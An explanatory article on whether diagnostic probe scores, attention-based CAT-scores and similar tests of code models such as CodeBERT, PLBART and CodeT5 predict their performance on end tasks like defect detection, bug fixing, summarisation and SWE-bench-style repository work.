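# Whether diagnostic probe results predict how well code models do practical tasks

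## What diagnostic probes measure and what they would have to predict

A code model is a neural network trained on large amounts of source code, usually by predicting hidden or upcoming tokens (words, symbols or pieces of either). Such models complete code in editors and flag bugs, and newer ones repair whole software projects. Measuring how well a model does one of these tasks is fairly simple in principle, because researchers can give it the task and grade the result. Finding out what the model has learned about code is harder. Since 2021, researchers have tried to do this with diagnostic probes, which are small tests of one thing at a time, such as how deeply a function is nested or what value a variable holds.

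Many researchers hope that probe results predict how well code models do practical tasks. For example, a model that represents nesting badly should presumably be worse at finding bugs in nested code. This has to be tested, and the answer depends a good deal on what the probe measures.

### From source code to a probe score

A code model splits a program into tokens and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector using information from the others, so the vector for a variable name can come to reflect where the programmer declared that variable. CodeBERT, an early code model, has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each vector. It places a special summary token at the start of the input, and researchers use that token's vector to represent the whole snippet. Training does not assign a meaning to any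 of these numbers in advance. If some of them track the complexity of the code, it is because this helped the model predict tokens during training.

Researchers use a linear probe to check what information a model's vectors contain. They freeze the model's weights and train a very simple classifier on the vectors, without giving it the code itself. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives the formula for the classifier's scores as Wh + b, where h is the vector, W is a grid of weights with one row for each possible answer, and b holds one offset per answer. The classifier predicts the answer with the highest score. With ten possible answers and 768 numbers per vector, it has 7,690 adjustable numbers, compared with 125 million in CodeBERT.

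Karmakar and Robbes applied diagnostic probing, a method from language research, to code in *What do pre-trained code models know about code?* (2021). They expanded it to a suite of 15 probes in *INSPECT* (2023). One probe tests for cyclomatic complexity, the number of linearly independent paths through a method. The standard count is 1 for straight-line code, plus 1 for each "if" or loop, but the suite's labels start from 0.

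1. Collect 10,000 Java methods, 1,000 for each complexity value from 0 to 9, and leave out trivial ones that only read or set a field. Because the ten groups are the same size, blind guessing scores 10%.
2. Run every method through the frozen model and store the summary token's vector at each layer. For CodeBERT that makes twelve vectors per method.
3. Train a separate linear classifier for each layer on 60% of the methods, and use another 20% to tune its settings.
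4. Score each classifier on the remaining 2,000 methods, which it has not met before.
5. Repeat all of this with BERT, a model of similar design that learned from English books and Wikipedia and had no training on source code.

CodeBERT's best layer reached 39.5% accuracy, almost four times the 10% expected by chance, so its vectors look informative. But BERT, which was not trained on code, achieved most of the same gain. Its best layer reached 34.6%, which is 24.6 points above chance, compared with 29.5 for CodeBERT.

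It isn't clear what the classifier detects in BERT's vectors. It may be method length, since longer methods tend to branch more. Karmakar and Robbes think length had limited influence, because one of the best models on their length probe was among the weakest on complexity. The 4.9-point gap is larger than the sampling error, which is roughly one point per score with 2,000 test methods. But the gap may not be very stable. In their 2021 paper, which used a different sample of Java methods, BERT scored about a point higher than CodeBERT. Karmakar and Robbes advised readers of that paper to look at differences between models and layers rather than at raw accuracy.

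Researchers use a weak classifier because a more powerful one might learn to work out complexity for itself, and its score would then reflect its own ability as much as the model's. Gorgone and Carcassi (2026), in *TypeProbe*, looked for data types in the vectors of two newer models, SantaCoder and CodeLlama. As a further check, they trained identical classifiers on random labels and subtracted their accuracy from that of the real classifiers. The random-label classifiers stayed near chance, so the classifiers were not simply memorising.

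*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a linear probe can fail to detect information that is present in a form it can't decode, and reports that a non-linear probe has recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones. A probe may also detect information that the model can't use. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) notes that the model's own later layers may be unable to decode what an outside classifier finds in a vector.

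### Four kinds of diagnostic

Linear probes are the classic diagnostic probes, but researchers studying code models use at least three other kinds of narrow test for much the same purpose.

One method examines attention, the mechanism by which a layer sets how much each token's vector draws on every other token's. It compares attention with the code's syntax tree, which a parser produces to represent the program's nested constructs. The CAT-score of Chen and colleagues, as Karmakar and Robbes describe it, relates a layer's table of attention weights to a table of distances between nodes in the tree. This requires no trained classifier, so it avoids the risk that a probe learns the task by itself. But attention patterns show where information may flow without identifying that information.

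Behavioural tests grade a model's answers without examining its internals. *CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) includes one that hides the word "max" or "min" in a piece of code and has the model choose between the two. It has 2,615 cases in six programming languages, and random guessing would get about half of them right. Other behavioural tests require the model to trace a program's execution without running it, stating which lines run and what values the variables take. A good score on these tests is better evidence of usable skill than a good linear probe result, because the model must act on what it has learned. A bad score is harder to interpret, since the model may either lack the skill or just be unused to the question format.

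The newest sort of diagnostic measures how probable a model finds an action that is known to be right. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, take a successful run by a finished coding agent and replay it until they reach the first step after which the project's tests pass. They then compute the probability that some other, untuned model gives to the action at that step, and express it in bits per byte:

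bits per byte = −(sum of log₂ p over the action's tokens) ÷ (length of the action in bytes)

Suppose an action has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2. These correspond to 1, 2, 1 and 1 bits, or five in total. If the action is 20 bytes long, the score is 5/20, or 0.25 bits per byte, and lower is better. Dividing by bytes makes the score comparable across models that split text into tokens differently. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that two actions can get nearly the same score even when a single wrong character makes one of them fail.

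These methods also differ in the access they need. Linear probes and attention scores require access to a model's internals. Karmakar and Robbes had to leave out Codex and AlphaCode, then the most successful code models, because they could not access them. For a closed model, outsiders can mostly use only behavioural tests.

### What counts as an end task

An end task is a job that somebody wants done for its own sake. In 2021, Lu and colleagues collected ten tasks, most of them end tasks. In defect detection, a model labels a C function as vulnerable or not, using a dataset of 27,318 hand-labelled functions from two open-source projects. In code completion, it finishes a line of code. Other tasks include repairing a buggy function and describing a function in English. Developers usually fine-tuned a pretrained model for such a task, which meant training it further on examples of that one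 job.

The border between diagnostics and end tasks is not sharp. The max/min test is in the same collection as defect detection, but it makes more sense as a diagnostic because programmers don't need a tool that only chooses between two words. Some tests have also changed roles over time. HumanEval, which *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced, consists of 164 hand-written problems. The model writes the body of a function from its name, inputs and description, and an average of 7.7 tests per problem check whether the result works. HumanEval was a demanding end task in 2021, but by 2026 Yu and colleagues were treating it as a possible predictor of performance on something harder.

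Working on a whole repository, the folder of files that makes up a software project, is harder. *SWE-bench* (2023) collected 2,294 real issues from 12 Python projects. Many of these issues require coordinated edits to several files, and the best model at the time solved 1.96% of the full set. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers screen the problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. A fix counts only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that already passed. The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems solved on the first attempt.

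Leading models had reached 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified by early 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting results on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models often failed. The tests or the problem statement had serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could also reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, but withdrew that advice after estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

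*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is a good guide to how well code models do practical tasks in late 2026. It has 100 new tasks that working engineers wrote for existing projects. The median reference solution changes 471 lines, and agents take a median of 33 to 166 steps per attempt, depending on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score, 67.3% with partial credit included. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its runs.

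Practical tasks have become much less like the probes that would have to predict them. The complexity probe tests one short Java method at a time, while an agent now works through dozens of steps in an unfamiliar codebase. Benchmark flaws can also weaken predictions, because if part of an end-task score reflects memory of a published fix, a probe could measure real skill perfectly and still predict that score poorly.

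### The question Karmakar and Robbes left open

Karmakar and Robbes's INSPECT suite examines models only after pretraining, before any fine-tuning. They say researchers should systematically investigate whether "better representations after pre-training translate to increased performance on end tasks", or whether fine-tuning is enough.

A model that scores higher on probes before fine-tuning might keep its advantage, because fine-tuning starts from whatever the model already represents. But fine-tuning also changes the weights, and a few thousand examples of buggy code might teach a lower-scoring model everything about nesting that the task requires. In that case the early probe scores would be accurate but would not help predict performance after fine-tuning. This problem is larger today because developers put a base model (one fresh from pretraining) through long post-training to turn it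 into an assistant or a coding agent, which leaves more room for early differences to disappear.

They also hoped that diagnostic tasks might help researchers form hypotheses about where a model will do badly, for instance that it will do worse on some parts of the data because it represents structure poorly. They cautioned that this would need extensive further work to confirm.

Probe scores could predict performance at the model level or the item level, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Model-level prediction forecasts which of several models will do better on an end task, which is what someone choosing a base model needs. Item-level prediction forecasts which problems a single model will get right or wrong, which would help a programmer decide when to trust the tool. Probes might rank models well merely because models with more and better training do better at everything,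 in which case they would not help identify the problems on which a given model fails. Item-level results could also mislead because some code is simply hard. The probe and the bug detector might both fail on a long method without either failure contributing to the other.

### Putting a number on the link

Model-level studies usually report a Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. It runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). Take five invented models:

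| Model | Probe accuracy (%) | End-task score (%) | Straight-line forecast (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 12 | 3.2 |
| B | 35 | 10 | 14.2 |
| C | 40 | 20 | 25.2 |
| D | 45 | 24 | 36.2 |
| E | 50 | 60 | 47.2 |

The two rankings are the same except that A and B are swapped. When there are no ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. A and B each have a d of 1 and the other models have a d of 0, so the result is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

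R-squared is stricter because it depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. It is the share of the variation in end-task scores that a forecast accounts for, and the forecast here is the best straight line through the five points. The squared errors of that line add up to 434.8, and the squared distances of the end-task scores from their average add up to 1,644.8, so R-squared is 1 − 434.8/1,644.8, or about 0.74. The line still misses D by 12 points and E by 13, so a probe like this would be good enough for picking the best model but unreliable for predicting a particular model's score.

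Both numbers can be high by chance when the sample is small. Five models can finish in 120 different orders, and five of those orders would give a correlation of 0.9 or better. Yu and colleagues had more models, but still only ten pairs of base and post-trained models. They correlated the base models' results on various tests with the post-trained models' pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified. The correlation was 0.830 for RepoBench, a test of code completion across files, and −0.394 for HumanEval. It was 0.964 for their own bits-per-byte score, about what one would see if three pairs of neighbours in the ranking had swapped places. With ten models, two unrelated rankings will show a correlation above 0.65 or below −0.65 about one time in twenty. The HumanEval figure is therefore consistent with no relation at all, and it does not show that skill at writing small functions makes for worse agents.

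## What probe suites found in early code models

Researchers built the first suites of diagnostic probes for code between 2021 and 2023. The models they tested, now obsolete, had between 60 million and 400 million parameters, and most could read no more than 512 tokens at once. Other researchers fine-tuned many of the same models for end tasks, so their probe scores can be compared with their task scores.

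### Four probes on four models

In their 2021 study, Karmakar and Robbes ran four probes on code from Java projects. Besides the complexity probe, there were three in which a classifier had to identify a token's type in the syntax tree (out of 20 types), sort methods into five length bands, or detect misspelled data types. They tested BERT and three code models. These were CodeBERT, CodeBERTa (a smaller model with six layers) and GraphCodeBERT, which also learned from data flow, the links between a variable and the places its value comes from.

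| Model | Code length (%) | Token type (%) | Complexity (%) | Misspelled type (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | 20.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 50.00 |
| BERT | 76.05 | 89.90 | 42.65 | 86.85 |
| CodeBERT | 68.15 | 89.45 | 41.40 | 93.85 |
| CodeBERTa | 70.35 | 92.55 | 40.80 | 90.10 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 71.10 | 85.50 | 46.70 | 97.20 |

BERT, which was trained on English text, beat every code model on the probe for code length and came second on those for token type and complexity. Karmakar and Robbes doubted that BERT had learned much about code, and thought it more likely that the code models captured these properties less well than people expected.

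The exception was the probe for misspelled types, where all three code models beat BERT. GraphCodeBERT did better with 100 training examples than BERT did with 10,000, so this probe seems to detect something that models learn from training on code. The length probe doesn't seem to, and it is hard to see how its results could explain an advantage code models have on practical tasks.

### INSPECT's fifteen probes

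For INSPECT, Karmakar and Robbes wrote mostly new probes and added five code models. PLBART learned by restoring corrupted Java, Python and English text. CodeT5 learned by filling in missing stretches of code, with extra training on identifiers (the names programmers give to variables, methods and classes). UniXCoder used syntax trees and comments, CodeReviewer used code changes and review comments, and JavaBERT used only Java.

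Several of the probes are harder than they sound. The keyword classifier might be trained on "int" and "double" and then tested on "float", so it has to find what the members of the category have in common. For the indentation probe, a cleaning step first removes tabs and line breaks, so the model has to infer the nesting depth from the remaining code.

| Group | What the classifier must tell | Blind guessing (%) | BERT (%) | Best code model (%) |
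|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Kind of keyword, operator or symbol | 10 | 54.0 | 79.2 (CodeReviewer) |
| Tokens | Kind of identifier | 25 | 67.8 | 79.5 (CodeBERT) |
| Tokens | Length band | 20 | 81.3 | 88.5 (CodeReviewer) |
| Mistyped code | Data type misspelled | 50 | 89.9 | 95.9 (GraphCodeBERT) |
| Mistyped code | Comparison turned into assignment | 50 | 65.3 | 83.5 (CodeBERT) |
| Mistyped code | Two neighbouring tokens swapped | 50 | 51.4 | 71.2 (CodeBERT) |
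| Replaced words | Identifier replaced by another | 50 | 54.6 | 71.0 (GraphCodeBERT) |
| Replaced words | Keyword replaced at random | 50 | 62.4 | 64.3 (GraphCodeBERT) |
| Replaced words | Keyword replaced by a similar one | 50 | 61.5 | 65.0 (CodeT5) |
| Counts | Number of different operators | 10 | 20.4 | 24.0 (CodeBERT) |
| Counts | Number of different variables | 10 | 22.5 | 33.7 (GraphCodeBERT) |
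| Counts | Number of ifs, loops and the like | 10 | 31.8 | 39.5 (GraphCodeBERT) |
| Complexity | Deepest indentation | 20 | 59.5 | 64.7 (CodeBERT) |
| Complexity | Cyclomatic complexity | 10 | 34.6 | 39.5 (CodeBERT) |
| Complexity | Number of execution paths, in bands | 10 | 29.0 | 35.4 (GraphCodeBERT) |

Karmakar and Robbes concluded that models struggle most with structure, meaning the counts and complexity measures. Only CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT beat BERT on all six of those probes. Models were much better at recognising a count of zero than any other value, so they could mostly tell when a method had no loops or branches but couldn't count the ones it had.

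The rows of the table are not directly comparable, because blind guessing earns 50% on some probes and 10% on others. They can be compared by how much of the distance from guessing to a perfect score the best model covered. For cyclomatic complexity, that is (39.5 − 10) ÷ (100 − 10), or 33%. It is 16% for different operators and 92% for misspelled types. For a randomly replaced keyword it is 29%, so on this measure some of the probes for meaning are about as hard as the structural ones.

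Across the whole suite, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT were essentially tied for first, with six wins each. CodeT5 was a distant third, followed by CodeReviewer and UniXCoder. BERT came sixth of nine, ahead of PLBART, CodeBERTa and JavaBERT. PLBART scored below BERT on 12 of the 15 probes and was no better than chance at detecting swapped tokens or a wrong identifier.

Size did not explain this order, since CodeReviewer was the largest model and CodeBERT was mid-sized. Karmakar and Robbes suspected that the pretraining tasks mattered more. CodeBERT, for instance, had been trained to tell real tokens from plausible fakes, which is close to what the probes for incorrect code require. If they were right, probe scores would be harder to use for forecasting performance on end tasks, because a model could score well on a probe just from training on a similar task.

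Both studies probed BERT, CodeBERT, CodeBERTa and GraphCodeBERT for misspelled types, complexity and length, using different samples of Java methods and somewhat different designs. The two rankings of the models are identical for misspelled types, a Spearman correlation of 1. The correlation is 0.4 for complexity and −0.6 for length. Four models are very few, but if a probe's ranking changes this much from one sample of Java to another, it probably won't predict the ranking on a different task.

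### Eight probes with stronger baselines

In *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, Troshin and Chirkova (2022) compared each model with the best simple baseline they could find for the same probe. They used the vectors of the tokens in question or an average over all the tokens, whereas INSPECT mostly relies on one summary vector per method.

Their eight probes cover:

- a token's position in the syntax tree
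- the depth of the whole tree
- whether the code declares a variable before using it
- whether data flows from one token to another
- which common name fits a variable whose name is hidden
- whether an identifier is the wrong one for its place
- whether a program solves a given problem correctly
- whether developers find a function readable

Code models did well on the first six. CodeT5 got 1.4% of the declaration cases wrong and PLBART 4.2%. On wrong identifiers, their error rates were 4.6% and 8.0%. BERT did worse than the code models on all six.

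Troshin and Chirkova designed the probe for correct programs to test whether models recognise code that computes the same thing. They used 934 Python submissions to one programming contest problem, which amounts to checking that every character in a string has an equal neighbour. The judges had accepted 550 and rejected 384, and right and wrong answers often look alike. CodeT5 misclassified 22.8% of them, compared with 41% for calling every program correct. But a simple classifier that only counted the words in each program did nearly as well, and so did BERT. The readability results were similar.

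Troshin and Chirkova concluded that the models lack a deeper grasp of what code means, and that this may limit their use in tasks that need it. They didn't test whether it limits performance on such tasks, and their evidence that the models lack this grasp is fairly thin, since it comes from a single contest problem and 200 functions rated for readability. In INSPECT, increasing the number of examples from 1,000 to 10,000 raised accuracy by almost five points on average, so a probe that uses 934 programs may well understate how much information the vectors contain.

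They also masked parts of the code to see what the models relied on. Masking keywords such as "for" and "if" made little difference to PLBART. Masking punctuation lowered its scores on almost every probe, to about BERT's level or below. Much of what looks like knowledge of syntax may therefore depend on brackets and semicolons.

PLBART identified wrong identifiers 92% of the time in Troshin and Chirkova's probe but only 50.5% of the time in INSPECT. Karmakar and Robbes suggested that INSPECT's version of the probe was more discriminating. The choice of vector may also matter. Troshin and Chirkova's classifier judges a single suspect identifier from that identifier's own vector, while INSPECT's has to detect whether anything in the method is out of place from one summary vector. PLBART's low score in INSPECT could be partly because its summary vector represents the method poorly.

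### What survived fine-tuning

Troshin and Chirkova also ran the experiment that comes closest to answering the question Karmakar and Robbes left open. They fine-tuned PLBART separately for five end tasks: translating Python into Java, writing Java from an English description, summarising Java in English, detecting clones (pairs of snippets that do the same thing) and predicting defects. Then they froze each fine-tuned model and ran all eight probes again. For comparison, they trained models of the same design on each end task without any pretraining.

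Training a model for translation left its probe scores nearly unchanged, so it had kept almost all its information about syntax, variables and data flow. Training to write code from English or summarise it in English usually lowered the scores slightly more. Training for clone detection or defect prediction lowered them the most.

Troshin and Chirkova suggest that translation does so little damage because both its input and its output are code. A model that has to produce a whole Java function must keep track of names, scopes and nesting. A defect detector only has to output yes or no, and training rewards whatever separates the two groups of examples. They think the heavier losses may mean that such models rely on spurious features of the data. A milder explanation is that a defect detector may not need some of what the probes measure, such as the likeliest name for a variable. The information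 doesn't seem to have just moved into a form that a linear probe misses, because a small three-layer neural network gave similar results.

This weakens forecasts made from probe scores before fine-tuning, at least for defect detection, because those scores measure information that the finished model has partly lost. That information might still have helped during training, but if the end task depended on it, one would expect fine-tuning to preserve it.

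Troshin and Chirkova found that models trained from scratch usually did much worse on the probes than fine-tuned pretrained models, and sometimes barely beat the simple baselines. *Unified Pre-training for Program Understanding and Generation* (Ahmad, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021), which introduced PLBART, gives end-task scores for a similar comparison. The model trained from scratch scored 61.64% on defect detection, only about 1.5 points below PLBART's 63.18%. In translation from Java to C#, it exactly matched the reference answer 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.6% for PLBART.

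Pretraining teaches a model much more than the eight properties this suite tests, so these gaps don't show that the probed information caused the gains. But they are consistent with the fine-tuning results. If early probe scores can predict performance on any task, translation looks like a better candidate than defect detection. Troshin and Chirkova fine-tuned only one pretrained model, so their experiment can't show whether probe scores would rank several models correctly.

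### INSPECT's ranking beside end-task scores

Published scores allow a rough test of whether a model's probe results predict its task performance. The table below compares each model's average accuracy on the 15 INSPECT probes with its scores on defect detection and bug fixing. Ahmad and colleagues report the defect-detection scores of CodeBERT and PLBART, and *Addressing Leakage in Self-Supervised Contextualized Code Retrieval* (2022) lists them together with those of GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5. The bug-fixing score is the share of buggy Java methods for which a model produced exactly the reference fix. Niu, Li and colleagues collected these scores from published results in *An Empirical Comparison of Pre-Trained Models of Source Code* (2023).

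| Model | Average INSPECT accuracy (%) | Defect detection, C (%) | Bug fixing, Java (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 60.6 (1st) | 62.08 (4th) | 10.8 (4th) |
| GraphCodeBERT | 60.1 (2nd) | 63.21 (2nd) | 13.2 (3rd) |
| CodeT5 | 56.6 (3rd) | 65.78 (1st) | 17.8 (1st) |
| PLBART | 50.1 (4th) | 63.18 (3rd) | 14.1 (2nd) |

The Spearman correlation between four models' ranks on the probes and on defect detection is −0.4, based on rank differences of 3, 0, 2 and 1. PLBART has the lowest probe average of all nine models in INSPECT, below even BERT, yet its published defect detection score is higher than that of CodeBERT, which has the highest probe average. CodeT5 is four points behind CodeBERT on the probes, but *CodeT5* (2021), the paper that introduced the model, reports that it significantly outperforms earlier methods on defect detection.

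A correlation of −0.4 is not evidence that good probe scores are harmful, because nine of the 24 possible orders of four models would give a figure that low or lower. If GraphCodeBERT and CodeBERT, which Karmakar and Robbes regard as practically tied, swapped places on the probes, the correlation would be 0. Adding UniXCoder leaves the correlation at −0.4. It averages 53.6% on the probes, and *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) lists a variant of it at 69.29% on defect detection.

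The defect scores are also close together. The test set has 2,732 functions, so PLBART's lead over CodeBERT is 30 functions and GraphCodeBERT's lead over PLBART is one. Sampling error is about 0.9 points per score. Fine-tuning the models again can change the order. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, a 2024 paper on hidden backdoors, reports 63.32% for CodeBERT, 62.15% for PLBART and 63.95% for CodeT5. For these three models, the correlation with INSPECT is −0.5 using the older scores and +0.5 using the newer ones.

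The benchmark itself may be part of the problem. About 54% of its functions are not vulnerable, so a program that always answered "not vulnerable" would score only eight points below CodeBERT. *Addressing Leakage in Self-Supervised Contextualized Code Retrieval* also lists code2vec, an older and much simpler model, at 62.48%, slightly above CodeBERT. On a clone-detection benchmark in the same paper, however, code2vec scores 1.98 and CodeBERT 82.67. Doing moderately well at this kind of defect detection apparently doesn't require a broad knowledge of code.

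There are other reasons not to rely on the comparison. INSPECT's probes use Java, while the defect data are in C. Of the four models in the table, only CodeT5 had C in its pretraining data, which might by itself explain its lead. The checkpoints (saved versions of a model) also differ, because Karmakar and Robbes probed a PLBART with additional training on Java. Niu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparing the Pretrained Models of Source Code by Re-pretraining* that published scores can't isolate the effect of pretraining exercises, since the models also differ in size, data and training settings, so they retrained 15 designs under common conditions. Their papers also give different published figures for CodeT5, 65.78% in 2023 and 65.02% in 2026.

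Bug fixing avoids the language mismatch, since both the probes and the task use Java, but the agreement is worse, with a correlation of −0.8. A likely reason is that PLBART and CodeT5 have a pretrained decoder, the part that writes output token by token, while CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT are only encoders, which turn code into vectors. To make CodeBERT repair code, Lu and colleagues had to attach a decoder that started from random weights. BART, whose design PLBART copies, learned from English and still scored 11.7% on bug fixing, ahead of CodeBERT's 10.8%. INSPECT can't measure the advantage of a pretrained decoder if it only tests how well a model encodes code.

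Decoder-only models did even worse on probes. Karmakar and Robbes tested CodeGPT and CodeGen but left them out because they severely underperformed and other factors were suspected of affecting the results. Codex was also decoder-only. But *CodeT5+* (2023) reports that a CodeGen model with 350 million parameters scored 63.1% on defect detection, one percentage point above CodeBERT.

It is fairer to compare models that share a design. Troshin and Chirkova probed two sizes of CodeT5, and the larger one made fewer errors on all three probes about variable names and their use. For wrong identifiers, its error rate was 4.6%, against 6.4% for the smaller model. The larger model also did better at defect detection in the 2024 runs, scoring 63.95% against 62.99%. This would be expected if probe results predicted task performance, but it is a single pair of models, the defect detection gap is about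 as large as the sampling error, and a still larger CodeT5 scored 63.51%.

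## Where attention falls, compared with summarization and vulnerability detection

Two groups of researchers have compared models' attention, rather than probe accuracy, with scores on an end task. One group compared code summarization models' attention with the syntax tree. The other checked whether vulnerability detectors rely on the statements where a vulnerability could be.

A layer sets its attention weights by scoring every input token for its relevance to the token being updated, then rescaling the scores to add up to 1. Each layer has several "heads" that do this in parallel with different learned settings. CodeBERT has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so it produces 144 tables of weights for every snippet. A large weight means that one token contributed a lot to another's vector at that layer. That contribution may still have had no effect on the model's answer, because later layers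 can discard the information.

### The CAT-score

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *CAT-probing*, measured how closely a model's attention follows the syntax tree. For each pair of tokens, they took the attention weight A and the distance D, which is the number of steps between the two tokens in the tree. They also added a direct link between neighbouring tokens, so neighbours are always one step apart. With a cut-off for each quantity, θA and θD, the score is:

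CAT-score = (pairs with A > θA and D < θD) ÷ (pairs with A > θA or D < θD)

A score of 1 would mean that the strongly attended pairs are exactly the pairs that are close in the tree. The table shows invented attention weights for the code "return a + b", with the tree distances in brackets. It leaves out each token's attention to itself.

| Token being updated | return | a | + | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
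| return | – | 0.40 (1) | 0.30 (2) | 0.10 (3) |
| a | 0.10 (1) | – | 0.35 (1) | 0.25 (2) |
| + | 0.05 (2) | 0.45 (1) | – | 0.40 (1) |
| b | 0.30 (3) | 0.35 (2) | 0.15 (1) | – |

Suppose attention counts as high above 0.33 and distance counts as short below 2. Five cells have high attention, six have a short distance, and four have both. Seven cells have at least one, so the score is 4/7, or 0.57. If the attention cut-off is 0.2 instead, eight cells have high attention, but still only four have both. Ten cells now have at least one, so the score falls to 4/10, or 0.4, although the model hasn't changed.

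In *CAT-probing*, Chen and colleagues count the top quarter of attention weights as high and the lowest quarter of distances as short. If attention were unrelated to the tree, both conditions would hold for 1/16 of the pairs and at least one for 7/16, which gives a score of 1/7, or about 0.14. The scores for individual layers range from roughly 0.15, barely above chance, to roughly 0.50, and tend to fall with depth.

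Before computing the score, Chen and colleagues also removed the types of token that receive little attention. The remaining types vary by language, and for Java they are "public", "return", string literals and punctuation. Because variable names are excluded, the Java score can't show whether a model connects a variable to its later uses. It mostly measures how the model treats brackets, commas and semicolons.

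### Four models that summarise code

Chen and colleagues computed CAT-scores for CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, UniXcoder and RoBERTa (an English model similar to BERT). They used 3,000 samples in each of four languages (Go, Java, JavaScript and Python). The end task was to describe a piece of code in English. They graded the descriptions with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a text shares with a human-written one.

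Excluding UniXcoder, GraphCodeBERT had the highest CAT-score, followed by CodeBERT and then RoBERTa, in almost every layer and language. Their summarization scores came in the same order. *CAT-probing* calls this "strong concordance" but gives no correlation coefficient. Two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six, and the tests in four languages aren't independent because they use the same three models.

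The order of the summarization scores may not be very stable either. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) published BLEU scores for the same three models after ordinary fine-tuning in *Structure-aware Fine-tuning for Code Pre-trained Models*. Five of the six researchers had also worked on CAT-probing. The last column of the table compares these scores with the CAT-score order.

| Language | RoBERTa | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | Spearman correlation |
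|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 17.72 | 18.07 | 18.41 | 1 |
| Java | 16.47 | 17.65 | 19.00 | 1 |
| JavaScript | 11.90 | 14.90 | 14.81 | 0.5 |
| Python | 18.14 | 19.06 | 18.06 | −0.5 |

The mismatch in JavaScript is trivial because CodeBERT leads by only 0.09 points. But in Python, GraphCodeBERT comes last, slightly below a model trained on English.

UniXcoder did not fit the pattern even in the original study, where its CAT-score was not the highest of the four models. One would expect UniXcoder to score highest because of its BLEU results and because its pretraining data included flattened syntax trees. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2022) report in *UniXcoder* that it averaged 19.30 BLEU over six languages, compared with 17.83 for CodeBERT and 16.57 for RoBERTa.

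Chen and colleagues think the reason is that UniXcoder was trained in three modes. In one, each token can attend to the whole input, in another, only to what comes before it, and the third combines the two. All three modes use the same weights, which might well produce an unusual pattern of attention. Training a UniXcoder in a single mode and computing its CAT-score again would test this directly, but Chen and colleagues did not do so. Guo and colleagues retrained the model without various components but never removed a mode.

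Another possible explanation is that knowledge of the syntax tree doesn't matter much for summarization, in which case a CAT-score has little to predict. The UniXcoder version retrained without syntax trees scored 19.33 on summarization, no worse than before, while the version retrained without code comments dropped to 18.97. The trees did help UniXcoder find programs that do the same thing, a task on which it scored 90.52 with them and 88.74 without. UniXcoder also learned to generate text during pretraining, while CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT need a new decoder for summarization, as they do for bug fixing.

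The explanation based on training modes could still be right. If it is, CAT-scores are comparable only between models with similar training, which would make them much less useful for choosing a model.

### Training attention to follow the tree

Wu and colleagues went further and trained the model to keep its attention close to the syntax tree. While fine-tuning it on its end task, they added a penalty for any mismatch between the first layer's attention and the distances in the tree.

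CAT-scores rose for all three models checked (RoBERTa, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT), as expected, because the penalty targets nearly the same quantity. More importantly, end-task scores rose too. Summarization improved in 19 of 20 combinations of model and language, and translation between Java and C# improved on every measure. RoBERTa gained the most on summarization, where its average rose from 15.08 to 16.41, slightly above CodeBERT without the penalty, while CodeT5 gained only 0.20.

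This is better evidence than a ranking of three models because it compares each model with itself. But any extra penalty can also help by discouraging a model from memorising its training examples. Training with scrambled distances would have tested whether that happened here.

Some of the gains may also be noise. CodeBERT's rate of exactly correct translations from Java to C# rose from 59.0% to 61.3% with the penalty, but it reached 61.5% without the penalty when trained on only 80% of the data. Less data should not help, so a difference of about two points may be ordinary variation.

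### How much depends on the cut-off

The toy example showed that a CAT-score can change with the cut-off. Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) found in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* that the cut-off can also change a study's conclusions. They mainly criticised a 2022 analysis by Wan and colleagues, which counted only attention weights above 0.3 and so discarded more than 99.5% of them. Most of the remaining weights match a link in the syntax tree, but they cover very few of the tree's links. The heads that looked best by this standard often just gave a high weight to the next token, which is nearly always part of the same construct.

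Anand and colleagues tried a range of cut-offs and found that 0.05 usually gave the best balance between false links and missed ones. At that cut-off, the match with the syntax tree got worse in the deeper layers of encoder-only models, which reversed Wan and colleagues' earlier conclusion that the last two layers capture syntax best.

The CAT-score is less vulnerable to this criticism. It uses quarters instead of a fixed weight, counts missed links against the model, and also falls in deeper layers. Still, a quarter is an arbitrary choice, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not entirely avoid setting such values by hand. The links they added between neighbouring tokens may also reward the next-token attention that misled earlier researchers, although removing some token types should reduce this.

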